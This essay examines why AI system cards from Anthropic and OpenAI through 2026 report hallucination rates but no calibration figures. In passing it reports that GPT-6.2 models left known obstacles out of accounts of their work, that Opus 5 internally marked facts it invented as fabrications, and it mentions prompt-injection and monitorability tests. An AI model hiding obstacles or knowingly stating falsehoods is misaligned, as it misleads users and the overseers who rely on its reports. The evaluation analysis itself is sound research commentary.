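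Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, has a section on honesty and hallucinations with five tests, none of which is a calibration test. No heading in its table of contents mentions calibration, though the card, which runs to more than 190 pages, could include a calibration figure within another test.

The first of the five uses the public questions from AA-Omniscience, which lets a model decline to answer. Opus 5 had a net score of 0.49, meaning its correct answers outnumbered its incorrect ones by 49 for every 100 questions. Anthropic reports that accuracy was 11% higher than for Opus 4.8 and that the hallucination rate was 6% higher. Opus 5 also declined less often than earlier Opus models.

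If those increases are percentage points, the newer model gave 11 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Whether this is an improvement depends on the cost of a wrong answer:

| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Change in points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 point | +5 |
| 0.75 | 3 points | −7 |
| 0.9 | 9 points | −43 |

The net score uses the first row. The two models break even at a target of 11/17, or about 65%, so a user who needs answers to be at least 75% reliable would have been better off with Opus 4.8's pattern of answers. If Opus 5 had given a reliable confidence with each answer, that user could have ignored the doubtful ones and kept the benefit of both models.

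The net score doesn't show whether Opus 5 can do that. A model with 70 right answers, 21 wrong ones and 9 refusals has a net score of 0.49, and so does a model with 60 right answers, 11 wrong ones and 29 refusals. Anthropic's chart of the three grades separates these cases, but it doesn't show how confident the model was in each answer.

Another of the five tests, "Overconfidence", measures only whether Claude reads the documentation for an unfamiliar command-line tool before running a command that could change the system, instead of guessing the syntax. A simulated teammate gives Claude an example command that would not have worked and asks it to do something similar. Opus 5 scored higher than every earlier model and came close to the maximum score of 5.

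This is a useful test of caution, but a model could pass it by always reading the documentation and still state false facts with complete certainty in conversation. Something like this seems to have happened. Opus 5 got nearly full marks on the overconfidence test, but Anthropic reports in the card's summary that it sounded confident surprisingly often when it was unsure of its answer. A calibration test would have shown how often Opus 5 was wrong at each level of confidence.

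The remaining tests have less to do with calibration. MASK uses 904 prompts to check whether a model contradicts its stated belief under pressure. A model that sticks to its belief can pass even if it is far too confident in it. The last two tests check whether Claude points out flaws in a data analysis and whether it investigates before taking a drastic action.

Anthropic also looked for doubt inside the model. It used a tool to translate the model's internal activity into short descriptions, working from transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning. One recurring pattern was that when the model invented facts, its internal activity represented them as fabrications. The transcripts came mostly from an earlier version of Opus 5 and were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. If the pattern holds more widely, the model has information about its likely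 mistakes that its answers leave out. Testing its stated confidence would then be more worthwhile, because developers could try to get the model to express that information.

### OpenAI's reports from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's later disclosures focus on hallucination rates. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes the Safety Evaluations Hub, a public page where the company reports those rates both at launch and between releases. In December 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 with an *Update to GPT-5 System Card*. According to a summary of the card by the news site Aigazine, 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses had at least one major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. The test prompts were designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and a model with web access graded the responses.

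Figures like these are closer to everyday use than a plot of exam answers, but like accuracy, they don't measure whether a model expresses doubt when it is wrong. Two models can both make major errors in 5.8% of their responses, even if one expresses doubt in most of those responses and the other sounds certain in all of them.

For the GPT-6 series, OpenAI moved to a harder set of conversations. The hallucinations chapter in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has one subsection, on performance in cases that users had flagged. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update for two other models, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, include the same single hallucination test. Users can flag only the errors they notice, so the test may miss confident mistakes that sound right, the kind that calibration is meant to expose.

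The table lists these documents alongside those in the review. It gives the main results on confidence and false answers, but a long card may include other figures under a different heading.

| Developer | Model | Date | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | Calibration plots and ECE, before and after post-training; factual accuracy |
| Meta | Llama 3 | 2024 | No calibration |
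| Google | Gemma 3 | 2025 | No calibration |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | 2025 | No calibration |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Ai2 | DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3, OLMo 3 | 2025 | No calibration |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Hallucination rate |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 2026 | No calibration |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | No calibration |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | No calibration |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Hallucination and abstention rates; test of checking command syntax |
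| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Hallucinations in cases flagged by users |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | October 2026 | Hallucinations in cases flagged by users |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | October 2026 | Hallucinations in cases flagged by users |

The honesty tests in the newest reports increasingly concern agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has a page on "blocker deception". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Because the models knew about these obstacles, the finding does not address calibration, which is how well a model judges what it does not know.

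Perplexity, an older measure based on probabilities, has come back. According to thezvi, in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a way to track progress in AI. Perplexity penalizes miscalibration, but base models have not yet gone through post-training. GPT-4 was well calibrated at that stage, so a base model's good perplexity would not show the loss of calibration after post-training that OpenAI plotted in 2023.

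### Why the plots did not return

In the Astra card, OpenAI writes that it dropped two older prompt-injection tests, which check whether hidden instructions can hijack a model, because recent models had saturated them. It had introduced its harder safety benchmarks for a similar reason. Saturation would not apply to calibration, because GPT-4's second plot showed plenty of room for improvement. The explanations below are inferences from what developers published and when.

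The old plot has become less informative because many reasoning models' probabilities for the final answer letter reflect little of their uncertainty. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, always reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra does too. This is a good reason to drop the format OpenAI used in 2023, but Llama 3's report also lacked a calibration result, and that model came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI's researchers also showed in the SimpleQA paper that they could measure a reasoning model's calibration from its stated confidence and from how often it repeated the same answer.

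Developers might also have wanted to hide unflattering results, but that alone is a weak explanation for the missing calibration figures. The certainty of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini suggests that their calibration plots might have looked bad. But OpenAI published an unflattering plot for GPT-4, and OpenAI and Anthropic both still report bad news about other qualities. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and Anthropic put Opus 5's higher hallucination rate in the summary at the front of the model's card. Embarrassment may matter more when rivals publish no comparable figures, because a developer that publishes a poor ECE then looks worse than they do, even if its model is better calibrated.

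The argument that hallucination and abstention rates are better measures has more support. Most users care first about how many false answers they get, and these rates apply to ordinary conversations as well as exam questions. Kalai and colleagues, who included OpenAI researchers, objected to using calibration error to measure hallucination. Their objection is the closest thing to a stated reason from inside a developer, but it appeared in a research paper and does not explain the company's reporting decisions. It is also an objection to using calibration error alone. Developers that already report hallucination rates in a card could add a calibration figure as a separate measure.

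Reporting calibration on Humanity's Last Exam could take little extra work, because the standard prompt already asks for a confidence with every answer. The Opus 5 card has a section on the benchmark, and TecAdmin, quoting Anthropic's own table, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 74.2% with tools. Calibration error was not very informative when models got almost every question wrong, but it would be at this score. A model with 74.2% accuracy would have a calibration error of about 1 point if it always stated 75% confidence, and about 25 points if it always stated 99%.

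Low demand explains why developers have not taken even this easy step, and it is consistent with how much space their reports give to different topics. In OpenAI's Astra card, the chapter on hallucinations takes up about a page, while the chapter on monitorability, which covers whether people can detect misbehavior from a model's written reasoning, runs from page 43 to page 70. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has committed to testing models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the findings, but there is no similar commitment for calibration. A developer preparing a release has tests it must finish, tests rivals will compare and tests customers ask about, and so far calibration has rarely been among them.
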